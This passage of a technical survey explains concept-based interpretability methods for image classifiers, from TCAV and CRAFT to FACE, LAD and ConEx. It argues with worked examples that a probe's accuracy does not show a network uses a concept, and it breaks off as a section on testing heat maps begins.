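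### What a TCAV score measures

TCAV counts how many derivatives are positive and ignores their size. A concept that raises the class score by a tiny amount in every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that raises it greatly in half of them and lowers it slightly in the rest gets 0.5. A high TCAV score therefore means that the concept's effect is consistent, but it may be small.

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, the score is even less informative. Only average pooling and a linear layer follow, so the gradient is the same for every photograph. For any single concept vector, all the derivatives therefore have the same sign, and the score is either 0 or 1. An average of 0.8 over many runs means that 80% of the vectors gave positive derivatives. It doesn't measure the share of zebras for which stripes mattered.

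The derivative also measures only the effect of a small change, so it can be zero for something the network used, as in the earlier example of a score that had levelled off at 5.

The vector's meaning depends on the photographs used to train it. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because the training photographs showed suits and ties. The t-test guards against chance results, but not against bias from something that all the photographs of a concept share. A concept can also get a high score just because it often appears alongside the one the network uses.

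### Smoothing the vote

Repeated runs of TCAV can disagree most about the concepts that are hardest to judge. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the concept vector's dependence on which photographs the researcher collected. The vector's variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of photographs $N$ grows. The sign of the derivative therefore becomes stable if the concept has a real effect, but if the concept is neutral, the true derivative is zero and the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative, however large $N$ is. Each tested photograph counts as 1 or 0 in the TCAV score depending on that sign, so for a neutral concept its contribution keeps a variance of 1/4.

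The usual remedy is to split the photographs into $s$ batches, train a vector on each and average the scores. Each vector then has fewer photographs behind it and is noisier. α-TCAV instead trains one vector on all the photographs and replaces the hard vote with a smooth one:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{d(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of photographs of the class, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of the derivative due to the choice of concept photographs, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If $\tau_i$ is 0.05 and $\kappa$ is 1, a derivative of 0.01 counts as 0.58 and one of 0.15 counts as 0.999, whereas TCAV would count both as 1.

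Schnoor and colleagues recommend either of two values for $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior preference for either sign. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same average as the batch method's score and about a third less variance.

This reduces the instability without removing it. For a neutral concept and $\kappa = 1$, each term is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance falls from 1/4 to 1/12. Using more photographs does not lower the variance further.

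In tests on bird photographs, smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts. How the birds were compared mattered more. Schnoor and colleagues built one reference vector for each attribute by comparing all birds that had it with all birds that did not, and another by making this comparison within each species and averaging the results. The share of photographs with a positive derivative could differ considerably between the two vectors, because one built from all birds partly represents the species in which the attribute is common. Smoothing makes a score more repeatable but, as the paper acknowledges, cannot correct a vector that represents the wrong thing.

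### Concepts from clustered image segments

TCAV can test only the concepts that someone thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which looks for candidate concepts in the photographs of a class. ACE cuts each photograph into patches of similar colour at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 patches). It then enlarges every patch to the network's input size, runs it through the network and clusters patches with similar activations. After removing outliers, ACE treats each cluster as a concept and computes its TCAV score.

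For the class "basketball" in an ImageNet classifier, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. The researchers found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked, so the jersey is a plausible shortcut. When they removed the five most important concepts from photographs that the network had classified correctly, it misclassified more than 80% of those photographs. They also scattered patches of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of 100 classes, the network still gave the right class more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that the patches contain what the network uses for those classes.

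The evidence for what to call the clusters is weaker. Thirty people described each cluster in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These labels imply different hypotheses about what the network uses, and removing the patches can't distinguish between them, because a patch showing a face also shows a person.

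Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) object in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* that ACE divides the photographs without using the network's activations, so it explains regions of images rather than concepts inside the network. An enlarged patch is also unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to it unusually.

### Concepts from factorised activations

Later methods derive the concepts from the activations themselves. ICE (invertible concept-based explanations, 2021) introduced the use of non-negative matrix factorisation for this. CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, developed the idea further. It takes photographs that the network assigns to a class, whether correctly or not, cuts random rectangular crops from them and records the activations for each crop. These form a table $A$ with one row per crop and one column per filter. CRAFT then looks for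 two much smaller tables whose product is close to $A$:

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad \min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. If two concept vectors are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a crop with one unit of the first and two of the second has activations of (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 6). Since no entry is negative, concepts can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them look like parts.

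If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. This may split the concept into more specific ones.

#### Scoring concepts with Sobol indices

To score a concept, CRAFT varies its amount and observes the class score. It multiplies each concept's column in $U$ by a random number $M_k$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $k$ is

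$$\mathrm{Sobol}_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim k})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim k}$ stands for all the multipliers except $M_k$. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed. If $Y = 3M_1 + M_2$, the two variances are in the ratio 9 to 1, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If $Y = M_1 M_2$, each index is 4/7. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between the concepts.

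Unlike TCAV, which uses only the sign of an effect, Sobol indices measure only its size. The output $3M_1 - M_2$ gives the same indices as $3M_1 + M_2$, so a concept that counts against the class can rank as high as one that supports it. The indices are computed from large changes to the activations, so they do not depend on a gradient at one point. When Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking.

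#### A heat map for each concept

CRAFT also shows where a concept appears in a new photograph. It keeps $W$ fixed, finds the non-negative concept amounts that best reproduce the photograph's activations, and computes how each amount depends on the pixels. A method such as Grad-CAM can then draw a heat map of the pixels that produced one concept's amount, rather than a class score. The Sobol index separately measures how much the concept matters.

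In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts covered the ground and the astronaut's legs, and Fel and colleagues called them "dirt" and "ski pants", since people often wear ski pants to shovel snow. The explanation is persuasive, but it relies on names that people chose by looking at image crops. In a user study, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations predicted the network's answers better than people without explanations on two of three tasks, but worse on the third, which was to tell kit foxes from red foxes.

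### Keeping the network's predictions

A factorisation can reproduce the activations closely and still change the network's answer. Suppose a photograph has activations of 10 and 0.1, with class weights of 0 and 50. Replacing the activations with 10 and 0 gives a squared error of only 0.01, but the class score drops from 5 to 0. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found this in practice in *FACE*. When they replaced a ResNet-34's activations with CRAFT's reconstruction, the network correctly classified only 40% of the "train" photographs it had previously got right.

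FACE (faithful automatic concept extraction) adds a second term to the factorisation:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, q\big)$$

Here $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities for the original activations and $q$ is the list for the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \Vert q) = \sum_j p_j \log (p_j/q_j)$, is zero when the two lists agree. The absolute differences between their probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so a small divergence means the two lists are close.

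To compare methods, Bhusal and colleagues use two scores, which adapt a test long applied to pixels. Both rank the concepts by importance:

- **Concept deletion** removes the concepts from the activations one at a time, most important first, and records the network's accuracy. The score is the area above the accuracy curve.
- **Concept insertion** starts with blank activations and adds the concepts in the same order. The score is the area below the curve.

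Higher scores are better for both measures. A deletion score of 0.9 means that accuracy averaged about 0.1 over the whole removal. With 25 concepts, a network would score roughly this if it failed after losing two or three of them. On ten ImageNet classes, FACE scored 0.891 for deletion, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE.

These scores are higher when influence is concentrated in a few concepts. A factorisation that put a class's typical activation into one concept would score almost perfectly on both, because adding or removing that concept would immediately restore or destroy the network's answer. But it would not have separated the class into anything a person could learn from.

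The added term protects the prediction only when all the concepts are present. It cannot choose between different sets of concepts that give the same reconstruction. Take two crops and two filters, one for hulls and one for water:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\1&2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\1&2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2&1\\1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

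In each product, the rows of the right-hand matrix are the concepts. One factorisation has pure "hull" and pure "water", and the other has "hull with some water" and "water with some hull". Both reproduce the activations exactly, so they give the same predictions. A large set of crops constrains the factorisation more, but Fel and colleagues note that it is generally not unique.

FACE's most striking examples therefore need caution. For a network that recognises grey hair, CRAFT's top concept covered hair and FACE's covered facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. But on the portraits this example comes from, FACE's deletion score was only slightly higher than CRAFT's (0.635 against 0.604). Running the network on photographs of grey-haired people with altered faces would test the conclusion directly. Bhusal and colleagues also list the lack of a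 user study as a limitation, so it is unknown whether people find FACE's concepts as easy to interpret as CRAFT's.

### Tracing relevance through chosen channels

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no factorisation. Concept Relevance Propagation extends LRP, which passes shares of the output back through the network to the pixels. At a chosen layer, the method keeps the shares that pass through selected filters (also called channels), sets the rest to zero and continues to the pixels. This gives a separate heat map for each filter, and the map's values sum to that filter's contribution to the class score, as LRP computes it.

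A person still has to name the filter, usually by looking at the photographs that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead select the photographs in which the filter contributed most to a class, because a filter can respond strongly without affecting the network's answer. These photographs show how the network uses the filter for that class.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast, filters the researchers called "dots" contributed most, and "red spot" and "black eyes" filters also mattered. The "red spot" filter was relevant at both the head and a red stripe in the tail, a connection an ordinary heat map would not have shown. The researchers say the names reflect their "subjective understanding" of the galleries. A single filter may also respond to a mixture of features. One they called "animal on branch" received input from filters for wood and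 filters for colourful feathers.

### Choosing the names first

In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual order with a method called Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD). CRAFT and FACE find directions and leave people to name them. LAD starts with names and looks for directions that fit:

1. A large language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. Filters remove the class name and near-duplicates.
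2. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, estimates where each description applies. The software draws a small red circle at each position of a grid, usually 7 × 7, and records how well the marked image matches the description.
3. These similarity maps become the table of amounts, $U_{\text{CLIP}}$, which stays fixed. LAD learns only the concept vectors, by minimising the error in $A \approx U_{\text{CLIP}} W^\top$ with $W \ge 0$. Each row of $A$ now stands for one cell of one photograph.
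4. For a new photograph, LAD keeps $W$ and estimates new amounts from the network's activations, without CLIP.

With one table fixed, the fitting problem has no misleading local optima. Solving it takes 0.03 seconds per class, compared with 2.6 seconds for FACE. Computing the similarity maps takes longer, about six seconds per class in the researchers' timings.

Akash and colleagues compared the methods on a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class. The column for unchanged answers gives the share of photographs for which the network's top class stayed the same after reconstruction.

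| Method | Names its concepts | Unchanged answers | Concept insertion | Concept deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | Yes | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | No | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | No | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | No | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |

LAD's concepts restored the network's answer fastest, and removing them eliminated it almost as fast as removing FACE's did. Results were similar on photographs of scenes, and on photographs of the retina LAD had the best deletion score, 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. LAD finds directions that influence the network's output about as well as the best earlier method, and it also names each one.

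### Whether the names are right

The paper describes the concepts as both named and faithful, but its insertion and deletion scores test only the directions, not the names. Swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers" after fitting would leave every number in the table unchanged. FACE's higher deletion score also shows that the score doesn't depend on names, since FACE doesn't name its concepts.

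Akash and colleagues argue that the link to language affects which directions the method finds, not only how they are labelled. When the method learned the amounts freely instead of having them fixed to CLIP's maps, the insertion score fell from 0.973 to 0.942 and the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507. The network's predictions on the reconstructed activations did not change.

This comparison shows that the maps affect the directions, but not that the meaning of the words is responsible, because the two versions also differ in whether the amounts are fixed or learned freely. A better comparison would fix the amounts to wrong maps, such as those for descriptions of another class, or the correct maps with their positions shuffled. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the meaning of the words would have contributed little. CRAFT and FACE also learn their amounts freely, without language,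 and reached 0.808 and 0.939, so a high score does not require language.

A concept's name might also not match what its vector responds to in new photographs. CLIP's maps tie each vector to a phrase during fitting, but LAD estimates how much of each concept is in a new photograph from the activations alone. The vector may then respond to something that merely appeared in the same places as what the phrase describes. Electric guitars provide some evidence against this, since the map for "maple neck" covered the neck in several photographs, while FACE's leading concept moved between parts of the guitar. Measuring the IoU between LAD's maps and parts outlined by people would test this on many classes.

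In other cases the maps do not match the concepts' names. For photographs of skin lesions, "skin irregularity" and "irregular shape" formed a ring around a mole and left out its pigmented centre. LAD's deletion score on these photographs was only 0.418, though still higher than CRAFT's and FACE's. Akash and colleagues explain that removing concepts at the border leaves the evidence inside the lesion intact. On a vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded", which is not a visible property, marked the rocks and water around a crocodile. The deletion score was 0.02, but this is not a fair test because the class token kept its original information when the researchers altered the patch tokens.

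LAD also prints a percentage beside each concept's name. This is the concept's share of the reconstructed activations, calculated from the sizes of its amounts and its vector, without using the class score. The percentage therefore describes what the layer encodes, not what the network uses. The fitting does not involve the decision either, although the paper says that it retains only concepts "causally aligned with the decision".

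### Building vectors from named regions

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) connects names to directions more closely. A language model again proposes descriptions, but GroundedSAM, a segmenter that accepts text, then outlines the matching regions in the photographs. ConEx drops descriptions that the segmenter finds in fewer than 15% of a class's photographs or whose regions cover too little of the object. It then computes activations for the outlined regions, with the rest of each image masked out. The concept vector is the average activation for the chosen concept minus the average for other concepts.

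To explain a photograph, ConEx uses the vector to mark where the concept appears and multiplies this map by LRP relevance. A region therefore stands out only if it both resembles the concept and contributed to the score. The method then blanks the places where the concept is strongest and weights the map by the relative fall in the class's probability:

$$w_k = \frac{P_c(x) - P_c(x \text{ without } k)}{P_c(x)}$$

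If hiding the beak lowers the probability of "hornbill" from 0.8 to 0.2, the weight for "yellow beak" is 0.75.

Elisha and colleagues also measure how well a vector fits its name, which deletion scores cannot do. They compute the average cosine similarity between the vector and the activations of outlined regions that were not used to build it. On a ResNet-50, ConEx scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the best of three earlier methods. The comparison favours ConEx, since its vectors come from regions of the same kind. A segmenter error would also affect both the vectors and the regions used to test them. If the segmenter usually outlined the whole head when prompted for a beak, a vector for "head" would score well as a vector for "beak".

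ConEx's own concept deletion score cannot be compared with those of FACE and LAD. ConEx hides regions of the image instead of removing directions from the activations, and it reports the area under the curve, so lower is better. It scored 8.74 on the ResNet-50, against 9.56 for the best earlier method, so the regions it marks seem to matter to the network. But hiding a yellow beak removes both its colour and its shape, so the fall in probability is equally consistent with "yellow", "beak" and "yellow beak". Testing the network on a photograph of the same bird with its beak repainted could help to distinguish between these concepts.

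## Why a concept found in a network may not be one it uses

Many claims that a network uses a concept rest only on a probe or a concept mask that works well. The main objection to them is a short argument:

1. An accurate probe shows that a layer's activations contain information about a concept.
2. Later layers compute the class score from those activations and may ignore any part of that information.
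3. A network uses a concept only if changing the concept inside the network would change the output.
4. An accurate probe or a correct concept mask therefore does not establish that the network uses the concept.

The third premise is the definition of "used". The first premise holds if information about a concept can include information about something that often occurs with it. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a probe for parts of speech may instead detect how common each word is.

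A layer can hold information that nothing uses, even though training adjusts every layer to reduce errors. Ordinary training rewards correct answers and has no term that penalises unused information, so information from the photograph can survive until some layer happens to discard it.

Researchers tested this early on in language models. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues with showing in 2021 that probes can accurately read properties a model does not need for its task. That year, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe found in the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar's group found that how accurately a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the property matters for the task.

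*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar result for π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Removing features chosen for their close match to a concept left the robot's success rate at 93%, while removing those chosen for their correlation with the robot's movements lowered the rate by 14 percentage points.

### Stripes and grass

Take a layer with two units. The first is 1 if a photograph contains stripes, the second is 1 if it contains grass, and both are otherwise 0. The score for "zebra" is

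$$S = 3 \times \text{stripes} + 0 \times \text{grass}$$

A probe on the second unit detects grass perfectly, but grass has no effect on the score. A test of influence can show this if it uses the correct concept vector. The gradient of the score is (3, 0) and the vector for grass is (0, 1), so the directional derivative is 0. If the vector is estimated with small random errors, TCAV scores would average about 0.5 over repeated runs, which is the value for no influence.

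Now suppose that every photograph collected for "grass" also shows a zebra, while the random photographs show neither stripes nor grass. The activations are (1, 1) for the first set and (0, 0) for the second. The probe that leaves the widest gap between them has the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the derivative becomes

$$(3, 0)\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = \frac{3}{\sqrt2} \approx 2.1$$

The derivative is positive for every photograph, so grass gets a TCAV score of 1, the highest possible. The significance test does not detect the error, because new random photographs without stripes or grass produce the same vector.

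Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such a vector entangled, meaning that images containing a different concept score higher along it than images without that concept. Here, stripes without grass score 0.71 along the grass vector, and a photograph with neither scores 0. The TCAV score for grass therefore includes the effect of stripes, and the score alone does not show how much is due to grass and how much to stripes.

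Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the vectors of related concepts are suspiciously similar. They also found, on photographs of skin lesions, that the choice of comparison images can substantially change what a vector means. In the zebra example, adding striped objects without grass to the random photographs is enough to change it. The widest gap between (1, 1) and the two points (0, 0) and (1, 0) then lies along (0, 1), so the derivative returns to 0. But a researcher would think of adding those photographs only after suspecting that stripes were the problem.

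### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe's direction can be the wrong one for measuring a concept's influence even when the photographs are unbiased. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes two directions for each concept. Activations move along the encoding direction when the amount of the concept changes. The decoding direction recovers that amount from the activations.

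In the simplest version of their model, the activations at one place in the image are

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of the concept, $s$ is its encoding direction, and $\beta$ is the amount of something unrelated that moves the activations along $d$. A decoding direction $w$ has to respond to the concept and ignore the rest, so $w \cdot s = 1$ and $w \cdot d = 0$. Then $w \cdot x = \alpha$.

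Suppose grass raises only the second of two units, while bright light raises both equally. Then $s = (0, 1)$, $d = (1, 1)$ and $x = (\beta, \alpha + \beta)$. Subtracting the first unit from the second gives the exact amount of grass, so $w = (-1, 1)$. Let the class score be three times the first unit. Adding grass moves the activations along $s$, which changes the score by $(3,0)\cdot(0,1) = 0$. Moving the activations along $w$ instead changes the score by −3, or about −2.1 after scaling $w$ to length 1.

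With the probe's direction, TCAV would therefore show grass counting against the class in every photograph, even though the probe is perfect and grass is no more common in bright photographs than in dark ones. The probe's negative weight on the first unit serves only to cancel out the light, but the derivative includes that weight as if it were part of the concept of grass.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose computing the concept's direction as the average activations of photographs with the concept minus the average of those without it. Brightness is the same on average in both sets, so the difference in the example is (0, 1), as it should be. They tested this on images of artificial birds in ten classes. A single part, such as the wing or beak, defined each class and the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use that part. For VGG16 and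 EfficientNet, the vectors built from averages gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the probes' vectors gave scores closer to 0.5. For the wing in VGG16, noise in the probe's vector gave the measured influence the wrong sign. All the vectors worked for a ResNet-18. A poor direction can thus miss a concept that the network uses, as well as suggest one that it does not.

Using averages does not solve the problem of correlated concepts. If grass always appears with stripes and the comparison photographs have neither, the difference between the averages is (1, 1), the same mistake as before. If half of the comparison photographs show stripes without grass, the difference is (0.5, 1) and the derivative is still 1.3. The probe with the widest gap gives the correct answer of 0 in this case, so neither kind of vector is always safer.

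Pahde and colleagues found that the probes' vectors remained better at detecting whether a concept was present, so it makes sense to draw a concept mask with the decoding direction and measure the concept's influence with the encoding direction, $s$. Doumanoglou and colleagues combine the two for networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer. They multiply the amount of the concept in each cell, relative to a baseline, by $w_c \cdot s$, where $w_c$ holds the weights of class $c$. If grass has no effect on the class score, this product is zero in every cell, even where the decoding direction clearly detects the lawn.

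Their method finds pairs of directions without labelled examples. On a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, one version with 448 pairs detected named concepts with an average precision of 0.83, against 0.67 for non-negative matrix factorisation. However, its directions had less influence on the network's output, scoring 0.59 against 0.69 out of a maximum of 1. This score is an average over all classes, so a direction that matters greatly to only a few classes scores low. In VGG16, the new directions had more influence. The results therefore don't show that concepts people can name matter less.

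### A transformer that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what probes could read from a vision transformer with what affected its answer. The 12-layer network was trained to count black shapes in images. The images contained one to ten shapes, either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three, and the network counted them with 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

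To find out which tokens mattered, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another:

1. Run the network on an image with two objects, A and B, and store its activations. The network answers 2.
2. Remove B from the image and run the network again. It answers 1.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer replace the activations of a chosen token with those stored from the first run. Let the later layers continue from there.
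4. Compare the scores for 2 and 1. If the answer moves towards 2, the copied activations influenced it.

They also copied activations in the opposite direction to see whether the answer fell from 2 to 1. Separately, they trained linear probes to predict the total count from single tokens at each layer.

| Token | Where copying it changed the answer | Where a probe read the count with over 90% accuracy |
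|---|---|---|
| Object B, present in only one image | Early layers | Final layers |
| Object A, present in both images | Middle layers | Final layers |
| Class token | Final layers | By the middle layers |

The result for object B is expected, because copying its token in an early layer amounts to putting the object back. Object A is in the same place in both images, so copying its token adds no object, yet doing so in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. The token must have contained information about the rest of the image, although a probe could predict the count from it only poorly in those layers. In the final layers, probes could predict the count from object tokens very well, but copying the tokens no longer had any effect.

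Further examples suggest that the middle layers held only approximate information. With four objects in the first image and only the rectangle left in the second, copying the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 6 to 8, counting from 0. The answer never reached 4, and it stayed at 1 in layers 9 to 11. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

The design of vision transformers explains part of this, because the last layer's patch tokens cannot affect class scores that depend only on the class token. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) confirmed this for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. Editing its patch tokens at the last layer did not change the class scores in any of the 1,024 test photographs. In the counting network, however, copying the rectangle already had no effect at layers 9 and 10, where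 later attention could still have used it, so the network had learned not to depend on that token there.

A probe recovered the count from the class token in the middle layers with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the token did not change the answer, even though every later layer can read it. Huang and Chang suggest that the replacement made no difference because attention was still adding information from the object tokens to the class token. If so, the early copy of the count may have been redundant rather than ignored.

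The low probe accuracies are weaker evidence. A probe could miss information that was not in a linear form, or miss it for lack of data, since each probe had only about 750 training images and a token is a list of 768 numbers. The study also covers only one network and very simple images. It still gives good reason not to infer from a probe's accuracy whether a token influences the network's answer, since a token may have influence despite low accuracy or lack it despite high accuracy.

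### Background that cancels out

A concept can also have little effect on the class score even when later layers use every unit that encodes it. Suppose two units both respond to grass, with class weights of 2 and −2. Each unit affects the score, but adding grass raises both by the same amount, so their effects cancel.

Shu looked for this in trained image classifiers. In one experiment, Shu blended a faint texture into the background of bird photographs at 5% strength, leaving the bird's pixels unchanged. Shu then divided a layer's channels into four fixed blocks and estimated the response to the texture twice, once from a single block and once from all the other channels. The two estimates were much more alike for the same photograph than for different photographs with the same texture. In the middle of ViT-B/16, their cosine similarity was about 0.88 higher for the same photograph. This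 held for all four blocks, so information about the background was spread across the layer.

A second experiment measured how the contributions combined. If $t_k$ is the contribution of group $k$ to the change in a class score, the ratio

$$R = \frac{\big(\sum_k t_k\big)^2}{\sum_k t_k^2}$$

is above 1 when the groups reinforce each other and below 1 when they cancel. Contributions of 3 and 2 give 25/13, or about 1.9, while 3 and −2 give 1/13, or about 0.08. In a ResNet-18 that recognises pet breeds, Shu put channels with positive weights for the predicted class in one group and those with negative weights in the other. Over 444 photographs, the average ratio was 0.906 for changes to the background and 1.089 for changes to the animal.

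This supports the idea that a network can keep background information and partly cancel it at the end, but the effect is small. The background ratio was below 1 in only 266 of the 444 photographs. Cancellation is also not always specific to the background. When Shu grouped contributions in ViT-B/16 by their path through the later layers, the ratio was 0.284 for background texture and 0.277 for random changes. In Swin, another transformer, the texture's contributions reinforced each other.

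Whether a unit supports or opposes an effect also depends on which classes are being compared. Shu took 384 units in ViT-B/16 and weakened their response to the background texture by 10%. On 264 new photographs, this increased the texture's average effect on the gap between the scores for "American coot" and "brambling", but reduced its average effect on the gap between "black swan" and "ruffed grouse". Weakening a second group of 384 units had the opposite effects. Both gaps came from the same run of the network, so only the comparison differed. The effects were tiny, at most 0.0004 units of class score, but they show that "the network uses the background" is an incomplete claim unless the classes being compared are specified.

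### How far interventions close the gap

The argument applies to probes and masks, but many concept methods go further by changing something and observing the output. *OCCAM* (2026), for example, removes the image region of each concept, measures how far the class score falls and describes the falls as "genuine causal effects". Changing a concept can in principle show whether a network uses it, but in practice it is hard to change one concept inside a network without changing anything else.

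#### Activations that never occur naturally

An edit may produce activations unlike any that the network meets, and the network's response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with four activations. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

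$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

which is zero for all four. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network's answer changes to A. It looks as if the edit has found the direction by which the network recognises A. But the whole change came through the unit above, which has now risen to 0.5 and which no natural input ever activates.

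Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention moved the activations of language models away from their natural distribution. Results from such interventions can still be correct, because a shift that doesn't affect later layers doesn't undermine a claim about the output. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and testing the intervention in different contexts.

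The size of an edit can also matter more than its content. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied a network that mixes attention with another way of processing patches in sequence. They replaced the output of one block at a time with its average, then compared this with changes of the same size whose channels were shuffled, so that they no longer had any connection with what the block had computed. In the smallest model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, a plain vision transformer, real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled changes, so the comparison can detect when content matters.

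Removing a concept vector needs the same kind of control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control from amnesic probing that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions instead. If this does as much damage as removing the concept vector, the original effect was not specific to the concept.

#### Other units that compensate

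If a network's score is three times the larger of two units' activations, and both activations are 1, the score is 3. Setting either activation to zero leaves the score at 3, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Testing the units one at a time would suggest that the network used neither.

Trained networks behave similarly. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type together, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded far less. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer in a language model caused another to increase its effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such compensation is partly due to components that already oppose each other in the intact model. Either way, an edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use a concept.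 This applies to the robot that succeeded just as often without its concept features.

#### Concepts that move together

Editing a concept out of a photograph may not remove it from the network's internal representation of the image. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the pixels of relevant concepts, such as the sea and the freight in pictures of ships. The models still gave the original class for 96% of the edited images. The removed concepts were still present in the models' internal representations, as measured by their concept vectors, and the paper concludes that the models had inferred them from context.

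That is plausible, since a ship makes the sea likely. But the vector for "sea" may also be entangled with ships, and so respond to the ship that remained in the picture. The vector's response would look the same in both cases.

Erasing the vector from the activations avoids the first possibility but not the second. In the zebra example, a photograph with stripes and grass has activations (1, 1). Removing the component along the entangled grass vector, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, leaves (0, 0), and the zebra score falls from 3 to 0. Grass therefore appears essential, although the network gives it no weight. In a photograph with only stripes, the same edit changes (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and halves the score, even though there was no grass to remove. It also gives the grass unit a negative value, which no photograph can produce.

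## Testing a heat map

Heat maps are easier to test than concept vectors because a researcher can change the marked pixels and rerun the network without editing its internals. Other tests take less work and don't change the image, but they measure something different.

### Overlap with the annotated object

The easiest test compares a map with an outline or box drawn by a person. Besides IoU, researchers use two simpler scores. The pointing game counts a success if the map's highest value lies inside the box, and its energy-based version measures how much of the map's heat falls inside. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) applies both only to objects that the network detected correctly.

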